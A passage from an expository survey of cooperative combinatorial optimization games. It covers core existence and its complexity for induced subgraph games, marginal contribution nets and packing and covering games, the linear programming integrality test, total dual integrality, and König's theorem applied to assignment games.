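Greco and colleagues extend the coNP result to games in which values may be slow to compute but have short proofs that can be checked quickly. This does not obviously cover vertex cover games. To prove that such a cost game has an empty core, one must show that Σ λ(S) · c(S) < c(N). A small cover for each listed coalition bounds the left side from above, but one must also prove that the whole graph has no cover smaller than c(N), and nobody knows a short way to do this for every graph. The journal version,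 *On the complexity of core, kernel, and bargaining set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2011), reports that the complexity of the core increases slightly for games based on NP-hard problems, which brings in complexity classes above NP.

### Induced subgraph games

Deng and Papadimitriou study games on weighted graphs that involve no optimization. Each player owns a vertex, and the value v(S) of a coalition S is the total weight of the edges inside S. They suggest thinking of the players as cities that share the income from the highways between them. Suppose highways 1–2 and 2–3 earn 4 each, while 1–3 loses 2. The three cities together earn 6. Cities 1 and 3 by themselves have a value of −2, because they cannot close the losing highway.

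One way to divide the total is the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution over all orders in which the players could join. In an induced subgraph game, an edge adds its weight when its second endpoint joins, and each endpoint is second in half the orders. Each player therefore receives half the total weight of the edges at their vertex. The three cities get 1, 4 and 1.

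This division can also be used to check whether the core is empty. A coalition S receives the full weight of every edge inside it and half the weight of every edge between S and the other players. It therefore receives v(S) plus half the total weight of its cut, the set of edges that leave S. If no cut has negative weight, the Shapley value is in the core. If some cut is negative, the coalitions on its two sides earn more separately than the grand coalition does, so the core is empty. For example, if the highway 1–3 lost 5, the total would be 3, but cities 2 and 3 could earn 4 without city 1.

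Finding a negative cut is NP-complete. Deng and Papadimitriou prove this by reduction from the maximum cut problem, which asks whether a graph with nonnegative weights has a cut of weight greater than a given number K.

1. Change the sign of every weight, so that heavy cuts become very negative. Let W be the total of the original weights.
2. Add two new vertices, and join each of them to all n old vertices by edges of weight W.
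3. Join the new vertices to each other by an edge of weight K − nW.

If a cut leaves both new vertices on the same side, the edges of weight W keep its weight from being negative. If it separates them, it crosses exactly n edges of weight W, one for each old vertex. These cancel the −nW, leaving K minus the weight of the corresponding cut in the original graph, which is negative exactly when that cut weighs more than K.

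Core existence is therefore coNP-complete for these games, meaning it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. Core membership is also coNP-complete. Computing a coalition's value takes only addition, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of coalitions. Greco and colleagues point out that the hardness result also applies to any compact representation that can express induced subgraph games at similar length. Their upper bound matches this hardness result, so more complicated value functions do not make core existence harder as long as the values can still be computed quickly.

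If no edge weight is negative, every cut is nonnegative, so the core is never empty. Checking whether an allocation x is in the core is then a flow problem. Each edge's weight flows from a source to the edge's two endpoints, in any proportion, and each endpoint i can pass at most xᵢ on to a sink. The allocation is in the core exactly when all of the weight can reach the sink. The core therefore consists of the allocations obtained by dividing each edge's weight between its two endpoints.

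Core questions are sometimes easier than computing the Shapley value. Deng and Papadimitriou also consider weighted majority games, in which each player has a weight and a coalition earns 1 if its members hold more than half of the total weight. Core questions are trivial in these games, but computing the Shapley value is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

### Marginal contribution nets

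An induced subgraph game cannot express even the tennis club's triangle. Each pair earns 1, so each edge must have weight 1, and the three players together would earn 3 instead of 1. Fixing this would require a term of −2 that applies only when all three are present.

Marginal contribution nets, which Ieong and Shoham introduced in 2005, allow such corrections. A net is a list of rules, each with a pattern and a value. A coalition earns the total value of the rules whose patterns it satisfies. The triangle takes one rule of value 1 for each pair and one rule of value −2 for the trio. An induced subgraph game takes one rule for each edge.

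Every game has a description of this kind. Each single player gets a rule worth what the player earns alone, and each pair gets a rule worth v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). Each larger coalition gets a rule worth its value minus the total worth of the rules for its smaller subsets. In the worst case, there are as many rules as entries in the table, in line with the counting argument.

Patterns may also require certain players to be absent, which can greatly shorten the list of rules. For example, the game in which every nonempty coalition earns 1 needs a rule for each of those coalitions without such patterns, but only n rules with them: player 1 contributes 1, player 2 contributes 1 if player 1 is absent, player 3 contributes 1 if players 1 and 2 are both absent, and so on. For matching games, the graph can still be the shorter description. The path abcd has three edges, but the construction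 above turns its matching game into six rules: 1 for each edge, −1 for each of {a,b,c} and {b,c,d}, and 1 for all four players.

The Shapley value can still be computed in time proportional to the length of the net. It is additive, so each rule can be treated as a separate game. If a rule only requires players to be present, they share its value equally. In the triangle, each player gets 1/2 from each of two pairs and −2/3 from the trio, for a total of 1/3. If a rule requires some players to be absent, those players receive negative amounts, because their arrival cancels the rule's value.

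The core is harder to analyze than in induced subgraph games because the test for negative cuts no longer works. Ieong and Shoham give a game with four players in which {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4} earn 3/4 each, all four players together earn 1, and every other coalition earns 0. No split of the players into separate groups earns more than 1. But weights of 1/3 on each of the three pairs and 2/3 on the trio give a weighted total of 5/4, more than the 1 that all four players earn together, so the core is empty. This proof uses four coalitions for four players, the most that the general bound allows.

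Core membership and core existence are both coNP-complete for marginal contribution nets. Ieong and Shoham found polynomial-time algorithms for nets whose interaction graph has bounded treewidth. In this graph, an edge joins any two players who appear in the same rule, and treewidth measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Their algorithm for core membership works through the graph piece by piece and records, for each small group of players, how close any coalition that extends it comes to blocking.

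Some easily described games need very long nets. In *A Tractable and Expressive Class of Marginal Contribution Nets and Its Applications*, Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues (2009) consider the game in which a coalition earns 1 if its size is odd and 0 if it is even. They prove that the number of rules must grow at least in proportion to (3/2)^(n/2), and that 100 players require more than 300 million rules. A single rule would be enough if patterns could use "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of its terms are true. Allowing arbitrary logical formulas as patterns makes the Shapley value intractable, but Elkind and colleagues show that it stays computable in polynomial time if each player appears at most once in each formula, as is possible for the odd-size game.

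## Why these games are studied

An algorithm can find the cheapest network for a group of cities, but the cities must still agree on how to divide the cost. *Operations Research Games* (Borm, Hamers and Hendrickx, 2001) describes the interplay between optimization and allocation as the main subject of the field. Other researchers use these games to measure how much computation a notion of fairness requires, or to apply theorems from graph theory to game theory and vice versa.

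### Sharing a cost or a gain

In 1973, Claus and Kleitman reviewed criteria for dividing the cost of a network. Granot and Huberman (1981), in *Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games*, quote one of them, "stability against system breakup", meaning that no group of users should gain by seceding. This is the core condition, and it limits how far some users can subsidize others. Granot and Huberman's example is a cable television network that carries signals from one station to several cities. If the cities divide the cost by a core allocation, no group of them could save money by building its own network from the station.

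In *Dominating set games*, regions share the cost of facilities that can each serve one region and its neighbours. In a core allocation, no group of regions pays more than serving itself alone would cost. Suppose that four regions a, b, c and d lie in a row and a facility costs 1. Facilities at b and c serve all four regions for a total of 2. A single facility at b could serve a, b and c, so together they pay at most 1, and d must pay at least 1. By the same argument, a must pay at least 1, so the end regions pay the whole cost even though both facilities are in the middle regions.

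For colouring games, Deng and colleagues suggest applications in which users share a resource and an edge joins any two users who conflict. A colour can stand for a time slot. Suppose a choir, a chess club and a reading group rent a hall at a price of 1 per hour. The chess club and the reading group can use the hall together, but neither can share it with the choir, so the three need two hours. In a core allocation, no set of users pays more than it would cost them to rent the hall without the others. The choir therefore pays at most 1, and the other two together pay at most 1. The total is 2, so the choir pays exactly 1, and the chess club and the reading group can split the other 1 in any way.

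Deng and colleagues also interpret the flow game as a way to share credit for keeping a communication network connected. With unit capacities, a core allocation gives any group of link owners at least as much credit as the number of separate routes their own links provide. However, it may not reward backup links. Suppose two parallel links lead from the source to a relay station, and a single link leads from there to the sink. The single link and either parallel link provide one route, and the whole network provides no more than that. The owner of the single link therefore receives all the credit, and the owners of the parallel links get none, although each parallel link protects the network against the failure of the other.

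### Computation as a test of a solution

Deng and Papadimitriou see "something obviously unfair about a concept of 'fairness' that requires a supercomputer". They argue that a solution concept is meant to guide economic decisions, so someone must produce a fair division or judge a proposed one. Herbert Simon's thesis of bounded rationality holds that real decision makers have a limited ability to reason. If computational complexity is a good measure of those limits, nobody can rely on players to carry out an intractable task, so a solution concept that requires one is a poor basis for decisions.

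The same reasoning applies to predictions. Anyone who predicts that players will settle on a core allocation must assume that the players can find one, or at least notice when some coalition could do better.

Deng and Papadimitriou compare several solution concepts in the game in which cities share the income from highways. Computing the Shapley value for n cities takes only about n² operations, but the core questions are coNP-complete if highways can lose money. The bargaining set is the set of allocations for which every objection by one player against another has a valid counter-objection. Testing whether an allocation belongs to it is NP-hard. The oldest concept, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is a set of allocations that do not dominate one another but together dominate all others. Deng and Papadimitriou knew of no algorithm, however slow, that decides whether such a set exists.

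How hard a computation is can depend on the task, even for one solution concept and one family of games. In the spanning tree game, a minimum-cost spanning tree directly gives a core allocation, so Granot and Huberman saw "virtually no bound on the number of users" for whom one could find a satisfactory division. But checking whether a given allocation is in the core is coNP-complete, as Chen and colleagues recount. Players who negotiate a different division may therefore be unable to tell whether it is stable, and an allocation outside the core might last because nobody finds the coalition that would block it.

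However, these hardness results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method solves every instance unless P = NP, but some method may still be fast on all the instances that arise in practice. The hardness proof for the highway game uses a very odd road map, with two added cities and their enormous profits and losses, and the difficulty disappears if no highway loses money. Deng and Papadimitriou caution that their results are informative only to the extent that such games are representative.

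Later work examines which features make an instance hard. Chen and colleagues allow one player to own many vertices or edges, and find that having few owners makes the core questions easier in some games but not in others. In matching and spanning tree games, one can evaluate every coalition when there are few owners. Ten owners, for example, form only 1,023 coalitions, however large the graph is. In vertex cover and dominating set games, the core questions stay hard even with few owners, because evaluating a single coalition is hard.

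*Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games* (2026) considers networks with a small vertex cover. It shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time preprocessing can always shrink the search for a blocking coalition to a problem whose size is polynomial in the size of the cover. Finding a blocking coalition can therefore remain difficult even on some networks with a simple structure.

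The objection that worst-case instances may not be typical is much stronger against hardness results than against algorithms. A polynomial-time algorithm is efficient on every instance, including typical ones. A hardness proof shows only that no algorithm can be efficient on every instance unless P = NP, which is weak evidence that real players will fail to find a stable division.

### Exchanging theorems

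Some facts about graphs imply facts about stability. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of routes from the source to the sink that share no link equals the smallest number of links whose removal separates the two. Deng and colleagues use this theorem to show that the flow game with unit capacities always has a core allocation.

A statement about cores can also characterize a class of graphs. A graph is perfect if, in every induced subgraph, the number of colours needed equals the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another. Deng and colleagues prove that a graph is perfect exactly when its colouring game is totally balanced, meaning that the game restricted to any coalition has a nonempty core.

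Borm and colleagues describe a similar result for mail delivery. In the Chinese postman game, each player owns a street. The postman starts at the post office, visits every street at least once and returns. Each player pays for one walk along their own street, and the game is about how to divide the cost of any extra walking.

Suppose that four streets form a square, a fifth runs along a diagonal, and the post office is at one end of the diagonal. Each street costs 1 to walk. Three streets meet at each end of the diagonal, so the postman cannot cover all five and return without repeating one, and the grand coalition has an extra cost of 1. However, he can walk around either triangle, or around the outer square, without repeating a street. These three coalitions have an extra cost of 0, and each street belongs to exactly two of them. Adding their core conditions therefore gives an upper bound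 of 0 on twice the total payment. Since the total must be 1, the core is empty.

A bridge is a street whose closure would cut the network in two. The general theorem is that the core is nonempty for every set of street costs and every location of the post office exactly when, after all bridges are removed, an even number of the remaining streets meet at each corner. Anyone can check this condition on a map without computing any coalition's cost.

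Some results about these games can be proved using several branches of mathematics. In a permutation game, each player has one job and one machine, and the players save money by exchanging machines. Borm and colleagues list three proofs that the core is never empty. One uses a theorem about square matrices of nonnegative numbers in which every row and column sums to 1. Another uses the existence of equilibrium in an economy with indivisible goods, and the third uses the existence of envy-free allocations.

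Deciding whether a colouring game has a nonempty core is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no condition checkable in polynomial time determines which graphs have a nonempty core. According to Deng and colleagues, complexity theory explains why a good characterization is out of reach in such cases.

### A short history

Shapley first studied the assignment game in 1955. In *The Assignment Game I* (1971), Shapley and Shubik used it to model a housing market in which each seller has one house and each buyer wants one, and proved that the game's core is the set of solutions to a dual linear program.

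Bird turned Claus and Kleitman's 1973 problem into the spanning tree game in 1976. Chen and colleagues credit Bird with proving that the core is never empty, but Granot and Huberman point out an error in Bird's proof and give their own in a 1981 paper. Kalai and Zemel published work on flow games in 1982.

Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi presented *Combinatorial optimization games* at a conference in New Orleans in January 1997. The paper describes many of these games by a single type of integer program and gives one test for whether the core is nonempty. The journal version, *Algorithmic aspects of the core of combinatorial optimization games*, followed in 1999.

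By 2001, the literature had grown so much that Borm and colleagues called a complete survey a "mission impossible". They grouped the games by whether the underlying problem was connection, routing, scheduling, production or inventory. Deng and Fang's *Algorithmic Cooperative Game Theory* (2008) surveyed the results on duality and complexity. Luo, Zhou and Lev (2022) surveyed the core and other solutions in operations management. *Cooperation in Conic Programming with Applications to Control, Production, and Portfolio* (2026) extended the approach from linear programs to a wider class of convex problems and reformulated many combinatorial games in those terms.

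### What the model assumes

The model assumes that players value outcomes in money and can pay one another freely. Shapley and Shubik consider this assumption most defensible in an open market, where many people trade for money, often on behalf of others. They add that people who avoid payments to third parties usually do so because of custom or ethics, not a fixed rule. The assumption fits kidney exchange less well, since most countries forbid payment for organs.

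Agreements must also be binding, which is how Borm and colleagues distinguish cooperative from noncooperative game theory. In the example with four regions, a and d pay for facilities at b and c. The core conditions assume that everyone keeps the agreement, so they would not help b and c if a and d could refuse to pay once the facilities were open.

The data must also be known, because each coalition's value is a definite number. But the users of a network may have to agree on how to share its maintenance costs before they know what they will be. Suijs therefore treats connection costs as random in a spanning tree model that Borm and colleagues mention. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) surveys work on games whose values are uncertain.

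Finally, a coalition's value in these games depends only on its own members. In the tennis club, a pair earns 1 whatever the others do. If the club had a fourth player, two pairs could compete for the same prize, and each pair's earnings would depend on whether the other pair entered. Games in partition function form, which date from 1963, allow for this by letting a coalition's value depend on how the other players group themselves.

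The model must also specify what a coalition may do with outsiders' property. In the spanning tree game, a core allocation can pay a player who provides a cheap route to the supply, but only because the others may not use that player's location without consent. Granot and Huberman also study a version that doesn't require consent, in which no core allocation pays anyone.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the core does not account for some sources of bargaining power. Shapley and Shubik note that it reflects what a coalition can do but not what it can prevent. They illustrate a related weakness with a market in which eight sellers and ten buyers trade identical horses. In the core, five horses change hands at a price between $21 and $21.50. A sixth buyer, who would pay at most $21, gains nothing. If that buyer left, the lower limit on the price would fall to $20, so the sellers might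 be willing to pay the buyer to stay, but no core allocation includes such a payment.

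## When the core is nonempty: the linear programming test

In the tennis club's triangle, it was enough to check pairs, and the pair inequalities were the constraints of a dual linear program. Deng and colleagues extend both facts to two general types of game, packing and covering games. Together, these facts give an exact test for whether the core is empty.

### Packing and covering games

Both types start from a matrix of 0s and 1s. For the triangle, the matrix has a row for each edge and a column for each vertex, with a 1 wherever the vertex is an end of the edge.

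| | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a packing game, the players own the columns. Each row stands for a joint activity, such as forming a team. Row i requires every player with a 1 in it and earns a fixed amount wᵢ. A coalition chooses rows to maximize its total earnings, but it must contain every player those rows require and may not use the same player in two rows. If every row earns 1, the triangle's matrix gives the matching game. The coalition of players 1 and 2 can use the row for edge 1–2 but not the row for edge 2–3, which requires player 3.

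In a covering game, the players own the rows. Column j is for sale at price dⱼ and serves every row in which it has a 1. A coalition buys the cheapest set of columns that serves each of its own rows at least once. It may buy any column and ignore outsiders' rows. If every column costs 1, the triangle's matrix gives the vertex cover game. The owners of edges 1–2 and 2–3 can buy vertex 2, which serves them both.

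These rules explain two definitions that looked like exceptions earlier. Suppose the matrix has a row for each vertex and a column for each edge. Then the covering game is the edge cover game, in which a coalition of vertices may buy any edge, and the packing game is the independent set game, in which a coalition may count a vertex only if it owns every edge at that vertex.

Other games need larger matrices. For the flow game with unit capacities, the matrix has a row for each route from source to sink and a column for each link. The colouring game is a covering game with a row for each vertex and a column for each independent set, since the vertices in such a set can share a colour.

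Adding members to a coalition never lowers its value in a packing game or its cost in a covering game. In the spanning tree game and the dominating set game on induced subgraphs, adding members can lower the cost, so neither is a covering game.

### One inequality for each structure

Let Sᵢ be the set of players that row i of a packing game needs. An allocation x of v(N) is in the core exactly when no share is negative and x(Sᵢ) ≥ wᵢ for every row i.

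These conditions are necessary because the players in Sᵢ can earn at least wᵢ by using row i on their own, and a single player can earn 0 by doing nothing.

They are also sufficient. Take any coalition S, and suppose that its best choice is rows 1 to k. The sets S₁, …, Sₖ lie inside S and do not overlap, so

v(S) = w₁ + … + wₖ ≤ x(S₁) + … + x(Sₖ) ≤ x(S).

The last step holds because any members of S outside these sets have shares of at least 0. Hence S does not block.

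For a covering game, let Tⱼ be the set of players that column j serves. An allocation of c(N) is in the core exactly when no share is negative and x(Tⱼ) ≤ dⱼ for every column j. The players in Tⱼ could buy column j by themselves, so they cannot owe more than its price, and shares in the core of a monotone cost game are never negative. Conversely, if a coalition T buys columns 1 to k, each member belongs to at least one of the sets T₁, …, Tₖ. Therefore

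x(T) ≤ x(T₁) + … + x(Tₖ) ≤ d₁ + … + dₖ = c(T).

It is enough to check single edges in a matching game, single routes in a flow game and single independent sets in a colouring game.

### The integrality theorem

The linear relaxation of the grand coalition's packing problem has a variable zᵢ for each row:

maximize the sum of all wᵢzᵢ

subject to: for each player, the z's of the rows that need that player add up to at most 1, and no z is negative.

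Its dual has a variable for each player:

minimize x(N)

subject to x(Sᵢ) ≥ wᵢ for every row i, and no x negative.

Deng and colleagues proved that the core is nonempty exactly when the relaxation has an optimal solution in which every z is 0 or 1. In that case, the core is the set of optimal dual solutions. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games*. For packing games, their argument reduces to the following steps.

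1. Every row needs at least one player, so both programs have admissible solutions. Let p be their common optimal value.
2. Any choice of rows that the grand coalition can make is also a solution of the relaxation, so v(N) ≤ p.
3. The dual constraints are the inequalities of the lemma. The core therefore consists of the admissible dual solutions whose total is exactly v(N).
4. Every admissible dual solution has a total of at least p. If v(N) < p, none of them has a total of v(N), and the core is empty.
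5. If v(N) = p, the admissible dual solutions with total v(N) are the optimal ones. By strong duality there is at least one, so the core is nonempty.
6. It remains to see when v(N) = p. If the two are equal, the grand coalition's best choice of rows is an optimal solution of the relaxation made of zeros and ones. Conversely, if such an optimal solution exists, the grand coalition can choose its rows and earn p.

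For covering games, the inequalities are reversed. The grand coalition's cost c(N) is at least the relaxation's optimal value p. The dual maximizes the total charged to the players, provided that the players covered by any column are together charged no more than that column's cost. This maximum is p, so the core is empty when c(N) > p.

Deng and colleagues call the theorem a "simple (but very useful) observation" in the abstract of *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games*, the journal version of their work. The proof is short, and most of the work in applying the theorem is finding out which graphs have a relaxation with a whole-number solution.

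### Dual solutions as prices

In a packing game, one can read each dual variable as the price of using a player once. The constraints require that the value of each row be at most the total price of the players it uses. If the grand coalition earns enough to pay every player's price, no group can earn more by leaving.

Compare an optimal z with an optimal x:

sum of wᵢzᵢ ≤ sum of x(Sᵢ)zᵢ ≤ x(N).

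The second inequality holds because, for each player, the z's of the rows that include that player add up to at most 1. Both ends equal p, so every term must match. The players in a row that the solution uses therefore together receive exactly what the row earns, and a player whom some optimal solution leaves out receives 0.

On the path 1–2–3, the optimal matchings are {1–2}, which leaves out player 3, and {2–3}, which leaves out player 1. Players 1 and 3 therefore get nothing in the core and player 2 gets everything, as the earlier calculation found. Vazirani uses the same reasoning for the assignment game, where only players in every maximum-weight matching get anything in the core.

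In a covering game, the dual variables are the players' payments. The players served by an object in an optimal solution together pay exactly its price, and a player served by more than one object pays nothing. On the path a–b–c–d, the vertices b and c form a smallest vertex cover. They both cover the edge bc, so bc pays 0 in the only core allocation.

### Two tests on the same matrix

For the matching game on the triangle, the relaxation has optimal value 3/2 but the grand coalition earns only 1, so the core is empty. The vertex cover relaxation is the dual of the matching relaxation, so its optimal value is also 3/2, but the smallest vertex cover costs 2. The edges can be charged at most 3/2 in total without giving some coalition a reason to leave, so this core is empty too.

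The two tests can also give different results. Suppose there are four players and any two can form a team. Two separate teams together earn 2. In the relaxation, each edge appears in two of the four vertex inequalities, so adding these inequalities shows that no fractional solution exceeds 2. The core is therefore nonempty, and its only allocation gives each player 1/2.

The vertex cover relaxation on the same graph also has value 2, with 1/2 on each vertex, but the smallest vertex cover has three vertices, because any two vertices outside a cover would have an uncovered edge between them. A core allocation would have to divide 3 among the edges, which is more than the relaxation's value of 2, so the core is empty. In *Some Duality Properties of Combinatorial Optimization Games*, Deng and colleagues also use a six-by-four matrix to show that a packing game can have a core allocation when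 the covering game on the same matrix has none.

This graph also illustrates two mistakes to avoid in using the test. The first is to check only one optimal solution. In the matching relaxation, putting 1/3 on each of the six edges also gives the optimal value of 2, so a computer might return this fractional solution even though a whole one exists and the core is nonempty. The second is to check only the optimal value. In the vertex cover relaxation, that value is a whole number, but no optimal solution is whole, so the core is empty.

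For some games, the relaxation's optimal value alone determines whether the core is nonempty. In an arboricity game, the players own edges, and a coalition pays 1 for each cycle-free set of edges it needs to cover its own. Liu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Prime Partitions of Matroids and Matroid Covering Games*, study a generalization to matroids, which are abstract structures with a notion of independence modelled on cycle-free sets. They prove that the core is nonempty exactly when the relaxation's optimal value is a whole number. This is because the true cost always equals that value rounded up. The value is the largest ratio, over all nonempty sets of edges, of the number of edges in the set to the size of its largest cycle-free subset.

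The triangle has three edges, and at most two of them can be chosen without forming a cycle, so the ratio is 3/2, the cost is 2 and the core is empty. The graph with four vertices and all six edges has a ratio of 6/3 = 2. Two paths of three edges each cover it, and charging every edge 1/3 is a core allocation.

### Five questions about a core

Deng and colleagues ask the same five questions about every family of games:

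1. Is the core nonempty for every graph in the family?
2. Is every core allocation a weighted average of simple whole-number objects, such as smallest vertex covers?
3. Can an algorithm decide in polynomial time whether the core is nonempty?
4. Can an algorithm check in polynomial time whether a given allocation is in the core?
5. Can an algorithm find a core allocation in polynomial time?

By the theorem, question 1 is whether the relaxation always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Question 2 concerns the dual, and its answer is no for matching games on general graphs. With four players, any two of whom can pair up, the only core allocation gives each player 1/2. The simple dual objects would be vertex covers of size 2, and this graph has none.

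The difficulty of the last three questions depends on the game. All three are easy for flow games with unit capacities, for example, but NP-hard for colouring games.

### What can make the test hard

Deng and colleagues measure running time by the size of the graph, because the matrix can be far larger. For example, if 31 stations lie in a line with two parallel links between each station and the next, the network has 60 links but more than a billion routes from one end to the other. Each route has its own row in the matrix.

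In a flow game, one can check whether every route receives at least 1 by treating the shares as lengths and finding a shortest route. If its length is at least 1, so is the length of every other route. In a colouring game, the corresponding check requires finding an independent set with the largest total share, which is NP-hard on general graphs.

Even when the relaxation is easy to solve, the test also requires v(N) or another way to recognize a whole-number solution. Computing the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, but Deng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing its size with that of the largest matching. For colouring games, no such shortcut exists unless P = NP.

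The theorem also depends on the limit of 1 for each player. Vazirani studies tennis clubs whose members can enter several tournaments. Suppose that player 1 can enter one tournament, player 2 can enter two, and the pair earns 1 each time it plays. They can play together only once. Neither earns anything alone, so every nonnegative division of the 1 is in the core. The dual minimizes x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and its only optimal solution gives everything to player 1, because player 2 has capacity to spare. Vazirani proves that in bipartite games of this kind, optimal dual solutions always give core allocations but may miss some. If all players have the same limit, the optimal dual solutions give the whole core.

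### Total unimodularity and total dual integrality

A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. If the constraint matrix has this property, the relaxation has a whole-number optimal solution whatever the weights on the rows. The edge–vertex matrix of a bipartite graph is totally unimodular, but the triangle's is not, because its determinant is 2.

Total dual integrality is a more general condition. A list of inequalities has this property if, for every objective with whole-number coefficients and a finite optimum, the dual program has a whole-number optimal solution. For a packing game, the core inequalities are x(Sᵢ) ≥ wᵢ and x ≥ 0. The objective x(N) has coefficients of 1, and the dual of minimizing it is the relaxation of the packing problem. If the core inequalities are totally dual integral, this relaxation has a whole-number optimal solution,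 so the core is nonempty.

Vazirani (2022) writes in *Cores of Games via Total Dual Integrality* that earlier work had relied only on total unimodularity. This overlooks Deng and colleagues' earlier result on colouring games on perfect graphs, where the inequalities for independent sets are totally dual integral.

Vazirani's own example is the independent set game on a perfect graph, where the players are vertices. The relaxation has a constraint for each clique, so the dual assigns money to cliques instead of players. A coalition gets credit for the full amount assigned to each clique that contains at least one of its members. Vazirani proves that the assignments satisfying every coalition are exactly the optimal dual solutions.

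Vazirani's definition of the core differs from the usual one because it lets several coalitions count the same money. For example, two neighbours earn 1 each alone but only 1 together, so the usual core is empty. Under Vazirani's definition, the clique they form receives 1, and both players are satisfied because each can claim all of it.

A later version, Vazirani's *The Investment Management Game* (2023), gives the result a more natural setting by replacing the players with a single investor who divides money among firms. Each clique is a firm, and its vertices are the assets it sells. The investor does not know which set of assets will be available, but can use the money at a firm if any of its assets is available. Only one set will occur, so the same money can be counted for several sets. Vazirani describes this as a game against nature, not a cooperative game, and notes that Demange and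 Deng had earlier identified total dual integrality as a general reason for nonempty cores.

According to *Alternatives for Testing Total Dual Integrality* (2008), Ding, Feng and Zang proved that testing for total dual integrality is coNP-complete, and Pap showed that it remains so when all coefficients are 0 or 1. This does not by itself make it hard to decide whether the core is nonempty, since total dual integrality concerns every integer objective, while the core depends on only one.

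### Nonlinear objectives

So far, the total earnings of the chosen rows have been the sum of their separate earnings. Du and colleagues allow rows to interact, provided that a combination of rows never earns more than the rows would earn separately. The proof of the lemma still works, with v(S) at most w₁ + … + wₖ instead of equal to it. The core is nonempty exactly when v(N) equals the optimal value of the linear program that counts each row at its separate earnings. When the core is nonempty, it is again the set of optimal dual solutions.

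When teams in the same coalition interfere with each other, a whole-number solution of the linear program no longer guarantees a nonempty core. One of their examples amounts to a matching game on a ring of four players, where only neighbours can team up. Each team earns 1 by itself, but two teams in the same coalition earn only 1 together. The linear program does not account for this interference, so its solution is two whole teams with a total value of 2. The grand coalition earns only 1, while each of the two teams could earn 1 by leaving, so the core is empty.

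Du and colleagues prove that deciding whether a quadratic matching game has a nonempty core is NP-hard, even on bipartite graphs. In these games, certain pairs of edges carry a penalty if a matching uses both. The proof is a reduction from a version of 3-SAT in which each clause has three literals and each variable appears twice unnegated and twice negated.

1. For each variable, draw a ring of four edges. Its two largest matchings stand for "true" and "false".
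2. For each clause, draw a vertex with three edges, one for each term. A matching can use only one of them.
3. Put a penalty on each pair of edges in which a clause relies on a term that the variable's ring makes false.

With n variables and k clauses, the linear program has an optimal value of 2n + k. A matching reaches this value exactly when it contains two edges from every ring and one from every clause and incurs no penalty. Such a matching exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Without the penalties, the graph is a collection of separate rings and stars, and its matching game always has a core allocation.

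The only hard part is deciding whether the core is nonempty. If the core is nonempty, any optimal solution of the dual program is a core allocation, and this program has only one constraint per edge. Du and colleagues can still test the core in polynomial time for one nonlinear objective, where a coalition maximizes the ratio of a matching's profit to its cost. They leave open the case in which rows earn more together than separately, because the sum of separate earnings no longer limits what a coalition can claim.

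## Matching, vertex cover, edge cover and independent set games

All four games come from the same matrix. The matching and vertex cover games use it with a row for each edge and a column for each vertex, while the independent set and edge cover games use its transpose.

When everything has weight 1, the relaxations for matching and vertex cover are dual to each other, so they have the same optimal value. Write ν for the size of a largest matching, τ for the size of a smallest vertex cover and f for this shared value. Then

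ν ≤ f ≤ τ.

By the integrality theorem, the matching game has a core allocation exactly when ν = f, and the vertex cover game has one exactly when f = τ. The relaxations for independent set and edge cover also form a dual pair.

### König's theorem and the assignment game

In the matching game, an allocation of ν among the vertices is in the core exactly when no share is negative and the two ends of every edge together receive at least 1. Giving 1 to each vertex in a vertex cover and 0 to the rest meets both conditions, but the total can exceed ν. In the tennis club's triangle, for example, a cover needs two vertices, while the club earns only 1.

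The matching game on a bipartite graph always has a nonempty core. The maximum matching size ν equals the minimum vertex cover size τ, so paying 1 to each vertex in a minimum vertex cover and 0 to every other vertex gives a core allocation. These games are the assignment games with unit weights.

Dénes König proved that ν = τ in a lecture of March 1931. *Graphs and matrices* (Szárnyas 2020) translates the lecture from the Hungarian. Let L and R be the two sides of the graph, and take a largest matching. A vertex cover needs a different vertex for each matching edge, so τ ≥ ν. Call a path alternating if it starts at an unmatched vertex of L and every second edge belongs to the matching. To find a cover with only ν vertices, König picks the R end of each matching edge if some alternating path reaches it, and the L end otherwise.

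To see that these vertices cover every edge, take any edge pq with p in L and q in R.

- Suppose p is unmatched. Then q has a partner, since otherwise pq could join the matching. The edge pq is itself an alternating path to q, so the rule picks q.
- Suppose p has a partner but the rule does not pick p. Then an alternating path reaches p's partner. If q is that partner, the rule picks it. If not, the path continues through p to q. An unmatched q would allow a swap along the path that enlarges the matching, so q has a partner and the rule picks q.

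On the path a–b–c–d with L = {a, c}, the largest matching {ab, cd} matches every vertex in L, so the rule gives the cover {a, c}. With the sides exchanged, it gives {b, d}. Neither run produces the third minimum cover, {b, c}. *Mapping Matchings to Minimum Vertex Covers* (2020) shows that König's method can produce every minimum cover if it may start from other matchings. The cover must then consist of the vertices of R that alternating paths reach and the vertices of L that they do not. If the method starts from {cd} alone, with L = {a, c}, the only alternating path runs from a to b, so the cover is {b, c}.

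The smallest vertex covers determine the whole core of an assignment game with unit weights. In any core allocation, the ν edges of a largest matching each receive at least 1 and the total is ν, so each edge receives exactly 1, unmatched players get nothing, and no share exceeds 1. If r is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the players in L who receive at least r and the players in R who receive more than 1 − r always form a vertex cover, because when the L end of an edge receives less than r, its R end receives more than 1 − r. Each player is in this cover with probability equal to the player's share, so its average size is ν. No cover is smaller than ν, so this one is a smallest cover with probability 1. The allocation is therefore a weighted average of smallest covers.

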